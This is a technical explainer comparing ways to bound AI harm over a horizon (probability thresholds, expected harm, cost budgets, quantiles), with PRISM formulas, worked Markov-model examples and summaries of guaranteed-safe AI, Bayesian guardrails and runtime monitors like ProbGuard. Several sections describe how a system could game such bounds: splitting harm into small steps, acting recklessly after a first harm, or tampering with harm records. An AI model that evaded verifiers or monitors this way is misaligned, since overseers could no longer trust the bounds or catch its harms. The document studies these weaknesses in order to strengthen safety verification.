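# Ways to bound AI harm within a time horizon: probability thresholds, expected cost, cost budgets and quantiles

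## Harm over a fixed period as a quantity that can be bounded

Some AI researchers want developers to prove mathematically, before they deploy a powerful AI system, that it will cause no more than a stated amount of harm over a stated period. They want to hold AI to a standard at least as strict as the safety certification already required for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Such a proof has to bound a particular number. Which number should it bound to show that an AI system is safe enough over a day, a year or a hundred steps of operation?

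Most proposals limit the probability that something unacceptable happens. One could instead limit the average harm, the probability that total harm exceeds a budget, or the level of harm that 99.9% of runs stay below. A system can comfortably meet one of these limits while breaking another.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this line of work its common vocabulary. In the paper, a guaranteed-safe system comes with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces something outsiders can audit, such as a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. In one example, an AI system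 screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could go into a pathogen, and the system has to establish for each sequence that the risk stays under a set limit.

They argue that the effort is worthwhile because testers can miss failures. Users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

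In the formal version, a specification is a function that takes a world model and a policy (the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions) and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the number falls in a permissible range. The definition doesn't specify what the number measures. It can be a probability, or average harm rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This rescaling is always possible if the model has finitely many states and actions and the period is finite.

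The framework has since attracted funding and some official interest. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out a programme for ARIA, a British government research agency, built around a "gatekeeper" that would have to prove, for instance, a bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and moves £18 million from machine-learning work into tools for modelling and verification. The thesis still uses a bound on the probability of a harmful outcome as its example of a specification. Narrower versions already exist. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and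 colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the probability that an AI agent violates a security policy.

### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A verifier needs the world model in a form it can calculate with. A common form comes from probabilistic model checking, a technique for verifying systems with random behaviour. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) names PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the technique's mature general-purpose tools.

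The simplest model of this type is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and add up to 1. In a Markov decision process, a decision-maker also picks one of the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next state depend on both the current state and the chosen action.

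*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses an example that will be useful below. After a routine first step, a system can attempt its task with a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends it back to the beginning, or a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. After a failure it can stop, or reset at a cost. The model fits in six lines if the states are given plainer names and the cost of each state is added to the cost of the action taken there.

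| State | Action | Cost of the step | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | go | 2 | working (1) |
| working | safe | 3 | done (0.3) or start (0.7) |
| working | risk | 6 | done (0.5) or failed (0.5) |
| done | finish | 0 | done (1) |
| failed | stop | 0 | failed (1) |
| failed | reset | 5 | start (1) |

The modeller annotates the model with labels and costs. A label marks the states that have some property of interest, and a state labelled unacceptable is a harm state, which here is "failed". A cost is a number attached to a state or an action. (Model checkers call these numbers "rewards" even when they represent losses, a convention that, according to PRISM's *Costs and rewards*, follows the classical literature on decision processes.) Labels and costs need not agree; in this model, "failed" has a label but no cost of its own.

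A policy determines how each choice in the decision process is made. Forejt and colleagues call it an adversary, and others call it a scheduler or strategy. Under the policy "always safe", the decision process becomes a Markov chain that goes from start to working with probability 1, and from working to done with probability 0.3 or back to start with probability 0.7. A policy can also choose at random, and its choices can depend on the whole history of the run, including how many steps have passed.

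That last possibility matters because harm counts only over a fixed number of steps, the horizon T, so a policy can gain by timing its actions, whether its ends are good or bad. Forejt and colleagues give a three-state example in which the reward depends on the state after exactly three steps. The best policy waits for two steps and then moves, and no policy based only on the current state does as well.

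If engineers have an analysable description of the AI's policy, the verifier can include it in the model and compute a single probability for each event. With a large neural network, they may have no such description. The verifier then leaves the AI's choices open and computes the worst value any policy could produce, so that the bound holds whatever the network does. This is standard in model checking, where a requirement counts as satisfied only if it holds under every policy. In the small example, the worst probability of reaching "failed" is 0.5 and the worst expected cost over four steps is 11.5. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, since nobody can model them accurately. The world model would list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the specification would have to hold for all of them.

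A bound that holds for all policies is pessimistic. If the available actions include a catastrophic one, the worst policy takes it, and the bound is useless. Such a bound therefore helps only if dangerous actions are already out of the system's reach in the model. Otherwise the verifier has to check the policy itself, or a monitor that can block its actions.

### Cumulative harm and the exceedance curve

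Cumulative harm, C, is the sum of the harm costs along one run, from the first step to step T. C is a random variable because chance affects the run. If the policy is fixed and no other choices are open, C has a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total. The small example, which uses cost in place of harm, has few enough runs over four steps to list every total and its probability.

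| Policy | Possible totals over four steps | Average | Probability of reaching "failed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always safe | 5 (probability 0.3), 10 (0.7) | 8.5 | 0 |
| risk, then stop after a failure | 8 (always) | 8 | 0.5 |
| risk, then reset after a failure | 8 (0.5), 15 (0.5) | 11.5 | 0.5 |

No run produces a total of 11.5, the average in the bottom row. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) notes more generally that an expected value can represent a system poorly when the distribution has a wide spread, a long tail or several peaks.

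Each of the four formulations reduces all this to a single number. An expected-harm bound limits the average of C and depends on nothing else about the distribution. Cost-bounded reachability fixes a budget and gives the probability of staying within it until some target is reached, here the end of the period. A quantile fixes the probability and gives the smallest budget b such that C is at most b with at least that probability. A probability threshold limits the chance of entering a harm state. Unlike the other three, it depends on which states a run visits and not on the total, and a long series of small losses can add up to a large C without the run ever entering a harm state.

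An exceedance curve keeps the full distribution of C by giving, for every harm level c, the probability that C is at least c. Engineers routinely draw these curves for dams and chemical plants. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* draws one for a system with two possible accidents, at most one of which can happen. One would kill 10 people and has probability 0.01 a year, and the other would kill 100 and has probability 0.001 a year. The probability of at least c deaths in a year is therefore 0.011 for c from 1 to 10, 0.001 for c from 11 to 100, and zero above 100. The expected loss is 0.2 deaths a year, half from each accident. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives this "probability times consequence" as an often-used definition of risk. A single accident that killed one person with probability 0.2 a year would have the same expected loss but a very different curve.

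The case for keeping the fuller description is old. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that society could mandate a level of safety through a "societal risk curve", the yearly frequency of adverse events of given sizes. Computing the whole curve need not take much more work than computing one point on it. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, obtain the full cumulative distribution, which is one minus the exceedance curve, with no more computation than a single cost bound needs.

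Even so, the curve describes only total harm up to the horizon. It does not show whether 1,000 units of harm came from one event or a hundred smaller ones, and it excludes harm after step T.

### Four tests and five policies

A running example turns each formulation into one test so that they can be compared. The horizon is T = 100 steps, harm comes in whole units, and a harm state is any single event that causes 1,000 or more units of harm. The numbers are illustrative, and no regulator or laboratory has proposed them. A unit can stand for any amount of money or injury.

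1. The probability of a harm state within the horizon is at most 0.001.
2. Expected cumulative harm is at most 5.
3. The probability that cumulative harm reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001. (Equivalently, the system gets to the end of step 100 on a budget of 999 units with probability at least 0.999.)
4. The 0.999-quantile of cumulative harm is below 1,000.

We will apply these tests to five policies whose harm is given. In a real verification, each policy would be a rule for choosing actions inside a world model, and the verifier would have to work out the harm that follows.

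| Policy | Losses | Probability | Cumulative harm at step 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | one loss of 10,000,000 within the horizon | 0.0005 | 10,000,000 or 0 |
| B | one loss of 1,000 within the horizon | 0.004 | 1,000 or 0 |
| C | 15 at every step | 1 | 1,500 |
| D | 9 at every step | 1 | 900 |
| E | nothing until step 101, then 10,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

(The letter C alone always means cumulative harm; the policy is always "policy C".)

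The policies' exceedance curves differ widely. Policy A's curve is flat at 0.0005 from 1 unit to 10 million. Policy B's is eight times as high and drops to zero just past 1,000. Policies C and D are deterministic, so their curves stay at 1 up to 1,500 and 900 respectively and then fall to zero. Policy E's curve is zero at every positive harm level, although E ends in the largest loss in the table.

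### Gaming a bound

A system games a bound when it satisfies the letter of the bound while causing harm that its designers wanted to exclude. This can happen without intent. Developers usually train a system to do well at some task, and a safety bound rules out some of the policies that training could have produced. If harmful shortcuts help with the task, training favours the ones the bound fails to count, and it can settle on one even if nothing in the system represents the bound, the verifier or the harm. A system that understood its verifier could reach the same policy on purpose, and the verifier would compute the same number in both cases.

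Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy for harm may track people's judgements well in ordinary situations but diverge from them under optimisation, so a specification for a strong planner may have to be very accurate. The paper also requires that a system be able, at least in principle, to satisfy its specification completely, which reduces the pressure to keep raising the score. That helps with a system that would otherwise maximise its safety score. It helps less with pressure from the task, which continues after the system has met the bound and can affect whatever the bound leaves out.

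Suppose, for example, that the designers of the six-line model above limit expected cost over four steps to 8. Always using the safe procedure costs 8.5 on average, which exceeds the limit. The only policy that meets it takes the risk at the first opportunity and stops after a failure, because stopping adds no cost. That policy fails at the task half the time, and a routine cost-minimising program would select it.

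## Bounding the probability of reaching a harm state

Test 1 of the running example limits the probability that a run enters a harm state before the horizon ends. Model checkers can compute this probability exactly for a small world model.

### The formula and the recursion

In 1994 Hansson and Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, a notation for statements about how likely something is to happen within a given time. In the version of the notation that PRISM accepts, test 1 is:

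`P<=0.001 [ F<=100 "harm" ]`

This formula means "the probability of reaching a state labelled harm within 100 steps is at most 0.001". P stands for probability and F for "finally". A Markov chain has a single such probability, but in a Markov decision process it depends on the policy, and the formula is true only if the probability is at most 0.001 for every policy.

Checking the policies one at a time would take forever, because a policy can base its choices on the whole history of a run. The verifier works backwards from the end of the horizon instead. Let m(k, s) be the largest probability, over all policies, of reaching a harm state within k steps when the run is now in state s. Three rules determine it:

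- If s is a harm state, m(k, s) = 1 for every k.
- If s is not a harm state, m(0, s) = 0, because no steps remain.
- Otherwise, m(k, s) is the maximum, over the actions a available in s, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × m(k − 1, s′).

The third rule works because the future depends only on the current state. After any action, the worst case is the worst case from the next state with one fewer step left, which the verifier has already computed. For the six-line model from the previous section, with "failed" as the harm state, the recursion fills in this table from the top down.

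| Steps remaining | start | working | done | failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

For example, with three steps remaining in "working", the risky procedure leads to failure with probability 0.5. The safe one leads back to "start" with probability 0.7, and the worst-case probability of failure from there is 0.5, which gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The verifier enters the maximum, 0.5, and can record "risk" as the action that produces it. By the end it has the worst-case probability and a policy that attains it, and engineers can use the policy to see what to fix.

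With small changes, engineers can adapt the third rule to related questions. If they know the policy, the verifier uses the policy's choice instead of the maximum. If they want to know whether any policy is safe enough, it takes the minimum, which is 0 here because a policy that always uses the safe procedure never fails. The computation for each step of the horizon is proportional to the number of transitions in the model, so an ordinary computer can easily handle a hundred steps through a model with a million transitions. It is harder to write a world model that is both small enough to process and accurate enough to trust.

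### How risk builds up over the horizon

Suppose a system enters a harm state with probability 0.00001 at each step, whatever has happened before. The recursion then reduces to m(k) = 0.00001 + 0.99999 × m(k − 1), starting from m(0) = 0. After 100 steps, the probability of having reached a harm state is 1 − 0.99999^100, or about 0.0009995. The system passes test 1 because this is about half a millionth below the limit. After 101 steps, the probability would be about 0.0010095, which is over the limit.

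Adding up the risks of the steps gives 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001, slightly more than the exact answer. The sum is never too low, even if a bad step makes the next one more dangerous, as long as each step's risk is estimated correctly. So engineers can divide an allowance of 0.001 among 100 steps and check each step separately.

The probability of reaching a harm state depends heavily on the horizon. A system that took one step a minute at the same risk per step would enter a harm state within a year with probability of about 0.995. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers deploy a system for a finite period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier, but each renewal adds to the total risk allowed. If the limit for each period is 0.001, the total risk can reach almost 0.01 over ten periods and 0.63 over a thousand.

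### Who proposes a probability threshold

Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as one language in which developers could write safety specifications. Another option they mention is to require that several linear inequalities over reachability probabilities all hold. This is a little more flexible, because one inequality can combine several harms. For example, a regulator could require that the probability of a blackout plus 50 times the probability of a fatal accident be at most 0.01.

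The two ARIA theses use a more complicated quantity. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives the example of an upper bound on the "counterfactual probability of someone being harmed by an AI controller". This probability counts a harm only if the person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing and chance events turned out the same way. One example specification in Ammann's May 2026 version also limits the probability of harm relative to a case in which the system does nothing.

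The comparison with doing nothing matters. Suppose that storms black out a town in 1% of all periods, whatever an AI grid controller does. If every blackout counts as harm, no controller can pass test 1, even one that never causes a blackout. The counterfactual version excludes blackouts that would have happened anyway. It is also stricter than comparing the total probability of a blackout with and without the controller. Suppose instead that a controller could prevent every storm blackout but caused just as many in good weather. The total would stay at 1%, so comparing totals would show no added risk, but the counterfactual version would count every blackout the controller caused.

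This version is harder to compute because the verifier has to compare two runs with the same chance events, one in which the AI acts and one in which it doesn't. A Markov decision process gives the probability of each next state for each action, but it doesn't specify which outcome of one action corresponds to which outcome of another. The modellers therefore also have to supply a causal model, and the simple recursion above is no longer enough.

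The 2024 thesis also says its proof certificates should support statements that if condition A holds at one time, the probability that condition B holds at a given later time lies within a stated range. Applied to harm, such a statement covers only whether harm is present at the later time, whereas the PCTL formula covers harm at any step up to the time limit. If a blackout begins at step 40 and ends at step 60, the run has reached harm within 100 steps, but the power is back on at step 100. To count that blackout, a modeller using the thesis's form has to add a label that stays on once harm has happened.

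In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that judges each action before the system takes it. They treat harm as a single yes-or-no event, written H = 1 when it occurs. The guardrail keeps many theories of the world and weighs them by the evidence so far. It blocks an action if the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory exceeds a limit. They prove that, with high probability, this highest value is at least the true risk, assuming the true theory is among the candidates. A critic argues in the forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* that nobody can establish this assumption without already having an adequate world model.

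Their experiment also illustrates how risks build up. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, for at most 25 steps. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, which was meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. One of the guardrails used the true probability of an explosion. Over 10,000 games, it kept explosions near zero when the limit on each action's risk was small enough, but explosions were frequent when the limit was 0.1. Bengio and colleagues point out that a risk of 0.1 on every action adds up to about 0.93 over 25 steps. Even with exact probabilities, then, a guardrail bounds harm over the horizon only if its designers derive the limit per action from the limit for the whole period. For 25 steps and a total of 0.001, the limit per action would be about 0.00004.

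### Why its supporters prefer a probability

To bound the probability of harm, a developer has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, but not how bad each one is. To bound the average harm, the developer would also have to decide how many injuries are as bad as a death, and how large a financial loss is as bad as an injury. Bengio and colleagues accept any definition of harm that sorts outcomes into harmful and harmless ones, so they do not have to choose between rival theories of how to measure it.

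A probability also has a fixed range, from 0 to 1, so a system that never enters a harm state satisfies the specification completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can be completely satisfied, so they exclude those that put an unbounded score on the state of the world.

Finally, people can compare a probability with risk limits in other industries. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to state the assumptions behind any claim to meet a risk limit, as developers of other safety-critical systems must, so that regulators and the public can dispute those assumptions. They also note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

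Such a comparison needs a common unit of time. If one step in the running example is a day, a limit of 0.001 per 100 days permits a risk of about 3.6% per decade, roughly nine times the modern figure for bridges. The comparison also covers only the frequency of failures, not their severity. An AI catastrophe could be far worse than a bridge collapse, in which case a regulator would want a much lower probability.

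### Predicting risk while a language-model agent runs

Some researchers already apply reachability probabilities to agents built on large language models. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, called Pro2Guard in its first version, that estimates future risk and intervenes before the agent does anything unsafe. One motivating example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that reacts only when the robot breaks this rule would act too late.

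ProbGuard builds a small model of the agent's behaviour from records of earlier runs. Domain experts choose yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and mark some combinations as unsafe. Each combination becomes a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard also adds a small constant to the count of every physically possible move, so that the model does not assign zero probability to possible moves that are missing from the records.

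The result is a Markov chain that already includes the agent's policy, so computing probabilities doesn't require maximizing over actions. While the agent runs, the monitor identifies the current state and uses PRISM to compute the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the monitor can stop the agent, ask the user for approval, or prompt the language model to reconsider its plan.

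Wang and colleagues tested the first version on simulated household tasks and compared it with AgentSpec, an earlier monitor that applies fixed rules. A run could both complete its task and enter an unsafe state.

| Monitor | Runs that entered an unsafe state | Runs that completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, stops the agent above 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
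| ProbGuard, stops the agent above 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, stops the agent above 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, prompts the agent to reconsider above 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe runs, mainly by stopping most of the work. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, ProbGuard did worse than AgentSpec on both measures. Prompting the agent to reconsider was the better compromise, reducing unsafe runs by about 65% while keeping about 80% of the completed tasks. However, 14% of the runs with this prompt still became unsafe at a threshold of 10%, because a language model can reconsider and carry on anyway. The threshold determines when the monitor intervenes, so whether the final risk stays below it depends on how well the intervention works.

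Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it predicted the problem in all seven, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead. At 0.7 it predicted only one, by about a third of a second. The long warnings partly reflect the low threshold. In one of the collision scenarios, every driving state they list has an estimated collision probability above 0.3, including 47% for an almost stationary car with nobody in front of it, so the alarm would sound from the beginning. The later version of the paper reports a longest warning of 15.84 seconds at a threshold that produced no false alarms.

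ProbGuard's formula concerns the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, with no time horizon. That works for a car journey, which ends at its destination. But if an agent runs indefinitely and has some small chance of becoming unsafe from every state, it will eventually become unsafe with probability 1, so no threshold below 1 can separate a careful agent from a reckless one. Limiting the number of steps removes this problem.

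### Harm above the line

A probability threshold counts all harm states equally, however large the loss. Suppose policy A loses 10 million units with probability 0.0005 and passes test 1, while policy B loses 1,000 units with probability 0.004 and fails. The average loss is 5,000 units for policy A and 4 for policy B. A developer who relies on the test could therefore reject B and deploy A, even though A's average loss is much higher.

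The same gap appears in proposals for supervising companies' AI agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes an engine that computes, before each action, the probability that the action will violate at least one of the organisation's rules. The organisation then maximises the useful work its agents do while keeping the expected number of tasks that end in a violation below a budget, such as 0.1. This is still a limit on probabilities, because the expected number is the sum of each task's probability of ending in a violation. An agent that sends one customer's phone number to an outsider uses as much of the budget as an agent that sends the whole customer database, provided the two violations are equally likely. Kaptein and colleagues write in a footnote that adding a cost for each type of violation would be trivial, and that they left it out to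 keep the framework simple. The formula would be easy to change, but someone would have to choose the costs, which a probability threshold was supposed to avoid.

Developers can partly solve the problem by using several lines, each with its own probability limit. For example, they could allow a probability of 0.001 for events of 1,000 units or more and 0.000001 for events of 1 million or more. Policy A would meet the first limit and exceed the second by a factor of 500. The set of inequalities that Dalrymple and colleagues describe can include several such limits. This approach still treats all losses above the highest line alike, so that line should be at a level beyond which nobody would care how much larger the loss was. For AI systems that could cause a global catastrophe, that level is very high.

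### Harm below the line

Policy C loses 15 units at every step, 1,500 in total, but never enters a harm state, so its probability in test 1 is 0, the best possible score. A policy that lost 999 units at every step, or 99,900 by step 100, would also score 0.

A system can get around the bound by taking ten small permitted shortcuts instead of one large forbidden one. Some harms also come naturally in small pieces, so a system that leaks one record at a time or slowly uses up a safety reserve may never cause a single event that anyone would call a catastrophe.

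### Nothing more to lose after the first harm

In the recursion, m(k, s) = 1 for every harm state, so once a run enters one, its contribution to the total probability is fixed, whatever the policy does next. Suppose a policy has an accident costing 1,000 units with probability 0.0009, and after an accident it loses a further 10 million at every remaining step. Test 1 gives 0.0009, the same as for a policy that has the accident and then stops.

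If developers train a system to perform as well as possible subject to test 1, the constraint does not discourage reckless behaviour after the first harm. Even before then, once a run reaches a state from which harm is almost certain, further dangerous actions barely change the probability of harm, so the bound has the least influence in an emergency, when care matters most.

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues avoids the fault if "harm" means a new harm from the action being considered. It then evaluates each action afresh and will block a second catastrophe as readily as the first. Their experiment did not test this, since each game ended at the first explosion. A verifier could do something similar by counting only new harms and requiring the bound to hold again from every state that a run can reach, including the states after an accident.

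Designers could also shut the system down after the first harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this is sometimes unsafe, for instance when the system is driving a car. They call for a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system into a safe state. The model then has to include the backup, and the designers need a separate bound on what can go wrong while the backup is in control.

### Moving the line

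The result depends on which states the designers label as harm. If they raised the limit for a harm state from 1,000 to 1,001 units, policy B's probability of reaching one would fall from 0.004 to 0 and it would pass, even though its behaviour would be the same. An outsider who saw only the proven probability could not tell that the limit had changed.

More careful definitions of harm still contain a choice like this. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different event would have led to a better one. The default is part of the model and depends on the context, and if the modeller sets it low enough, almost nothing is harmful. The do-nothing comparison in the ARIA theses has a similar weakness. When an AI system already runs a power grid, "doing nothing" could mean that the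 grid collapses. Everyone would have suffered a blackout without the AI, so no blackout it caused would count as harm. Comparing the system with the controller it replaced would make more sense, but the modeller would have to choose that baseline.

Ammann treats the choice as both political and technical. Part of the ARIA programme funds research on how the people affected by a system can deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, and on how to combine their preferences when they disagree. This addresses the worry that a developer might define harm to suit its own product. However, agreeing on a definition may take longer than proving the bound.

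The AI system may also be able to change which states are counted as harm. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that tampers with the mechanism for recording harm, so that harm goes unrecorded. As long as the mechanism works, the theories "harm occurred" and "the record shows harm" fit the data equally well, so data alone cannot settle which one the guardrail should use. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both theories among the plausible ones and counting tampering itself as a harm. A guardrail that uses the more pessimistic of the two can then block the first tampering attempt. It has to block that attempt, because after successful tampering the evidence favours the theory in which only the record matters.

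### Adding a running total to the state

Adding cumulative harm to the state fixes the fault that lets policy C pass. The modeller replaces each state s with a set of pairs (s, h), where h is the harm so far in the run. A step that causes c units of harm raises h by c, up to a maximum of 1,000, and every pair with h = 1,000 gets the label "harm". The same recursion then runs on the larger model, and the formula limits the probability that cumulative harm reaches 1,000 within the horizon, which is test 3. Policy C fails because it is certain to reach 1,000 at step 67, while policy D passes because it ends at 900.

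The new label can reverse which policy looks safer. In the six-line model, where cost again stands in for harm, the policy "always safe" never enters "failed", but its total cost over four steps reaches 10 with probability 0.7. The policy that takes the risk and stops after a failure enters "failed" with probability 0.5, and its total cost is always 8. A developer who limits only the probability of failure would choose "always safe", while one who limits only the probability of a total cost of 10 or more would choose the risky policy.

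The larger model has up to 1,001 copies of each original state, so the computation can take about a thousand times as long. Finer units of harm or a larger budget add more copies. Stopping the count at 1,000 keeps the model finite, but harm beyond that total is not counted. Policy A's loss of 10 million is recorded as 1,000, and its probability is still 0.0005, so the policy passes. A policy that has used up the budget can also go on causing harm without further penalty.

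## Bounding expected cumulative harm

Test 2 of the running example limits average cumulative harm over 100 steps to 5 units. Policies A and C pass test 1 but fail test 2, with averages of 5,000 and 1,500. The average also includes harm after the first accident. The policy from the previous section that loses 10 million units at every step after an accident scores only 0.0009 on test 1, but if the accident comes at step 50, its expected harm is about 450,000.

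To bound expected cumulative harm, developers have to put a number on every kind of harm, and the bound is only as reliable as those numbers. Even with the right numbers, expected harm can be low while disasters still happen too often.

### PRISM's reward operators

PRISM uses the letter R for expected values, as it uses P for probabilities. Test 2 becomes:

`R{"harm"}<=5 [ C<=100 ]`

The word in braces names which set of costs to use, since a model can have several, such as one for injuries and one for money. With `C<=100`, the model checker adds up the costs of the first 100 steps (`C` is PRISM's abbreviation for "cumulative"). As with P, the limit has to hold for every policy.

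The verifier works backwards from the horizon, as it does for reachability probabilities. Let e(k, s) be the largest expected harm over the next k steps from state s, and let c(s, a) be the harm of taking action a in s. Two rules determine e:

- e(0, s) = 0, because no steps remain.
- Otherwise, e(k, s) is the maximum, over the actions a available in s, of c(s, a) plus the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × e(k − 1, s′).

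For the six-line model, with cost in place of harm, the rules give this table.

| Steps remaining | start | working | done | failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.5 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 15.5 |

For example, with three steps remaining in "working", the safe procedure gives 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 and the risky one gives 6 + 0.5 × 7 = 9.5, so the verifier enters 9.5. The bottom entry under "start" is the worst expected cost mentioned earlier, 11.5.

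The average total harm is the sum of the average harms at each step, so the verifier can add them up without tracking how much harm the run has already caused. The model therefore stays the same size, without the running total that test 3 requires.

The formula in PRISM's *Reward-based properties* adds the cost of the state at the start of each step and the cost of each transition, but leaves out the cost of the state entered at the end of the last step. If a modeller attaches the cost of a disaster to the disaster state, a disaster at step 100 of a 100-step horizon adds nothing to the total. Attaching the cost to the transition into that state solves the problem.

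A second operator, `I=100`, gives the expected cost of the state the run is in after exactly 100 steps. In PRISM's example of a disk-drive controller, the cumulative operator can give the expected number of requests lost because the queue was full, while the instantaneous one gives the expected length of the queue at a single moment. An instantaneous bound suits lasting harm that can be measured at any moment, such as the contamination of a reservoir. It misses harm that ends before step 100, such as the blackout in the previous section.

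### Runs that never reach the target

The third operator adds up costs until the run reaches a target, so `R=? [ F "done" ]` returns the expected cost of finishing the task. In the six-line model, with no limit on the number of steps, the policy "always safe" incurs a cost of 5 per attempt and needs 3.33 attempts on average, for an expected cost of 16.67. The policy "risk, then reset after a failure" has an expected cost of 21.

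The policy "Risk, then stop after a failure" fails to reach "done" in half of its runs, and tools count the cost of those runs differently. PRISM returns infinity whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. PLASMA Lab's *Reward estimation for MDPs* describes a tool that estimates expected rewards by simulation and counts the cost up to the last state if a run misses the target. Under that rule, the policy's expected cost is 8. A third convention gives such runs a cost of 0, which lowers the expected cost to 4.

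*Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues, 2013) includes all three conventions in its specification language. It recommends infinity for minimising an algorithm's expected completion time, since a run that never completes should not look fast. It uses the cost so far for resources such as energy, which a system consumes whether or not it finishes. Zero suits maximising a reward for good behaviour without favouring runs that go on for ever.

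A developer who confuses these conventions can prove a different property from the one intended. Minimising expected cost in PRISM selects the "always safe" policy, because policies that sometimes give up have infinite expected cost. Counting only the cost so far makes giving up after a failure the lowest-cost option.

Using a harm state as the target is worse. Suppose we compute the expected harm before the first disaster with `F "harm"` and attach the disaster's cost to the disaster state. A policy that never has a disaster scores infinity because it never reaches the target. A policy that goes straight to the disaster scores 0 because PRISM leaves out the cost of the target state itself. An upper limit would therefore reject the safe policy and accept the disastrous one. For harm within a horizon, the cumulative operator avoids both problems.

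### Constrained Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy by trial and error, the expected-harm bound usually takes the form of a constrained Markov decision process. This is a decision process with two numbers on each step, a reward r for doing the task and a cost c for doing harm, and a limit d on the cost. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with a fixed horizon:

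maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

E is the average over all runs. The constraint is test 2 when the cost is harm, T = 100 and d = 5. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint and describes this one as among the most popular.

Bounding expected cumulative harm is popular largely because the resulting problem is easy to solve. For a small model, engineers can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear conditions. The unknowns are the probabilities that the run is in state s at step t and takes action a. The probability flowing into each state must equal the probability flowing out, which is a linear condition. The expected reward and the expected cost are both weighted sums of the unknowns.

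Suppose that in the six-line model the system earns a reward of 1 for finishing within four steps, and that the limit on expected cost is 9.3. These are the policies worth considering:

| Policy | Expected cost | Probability of finishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| risk at once, stop after a failure | 8 | 0.5 |
| always safe | 8.5 | 0.51 |
| safe first, then risk if that didn't work | 10.6 | 0.65 |

The best solution is to toss a fair coin to choose between the first policy and the last. The average cost is then exactly 9.3, and the system finishes with probability 0.575. But half of all runs follow the last policy, whose own average cost is over the limit, and 35% of all runs cost 13.

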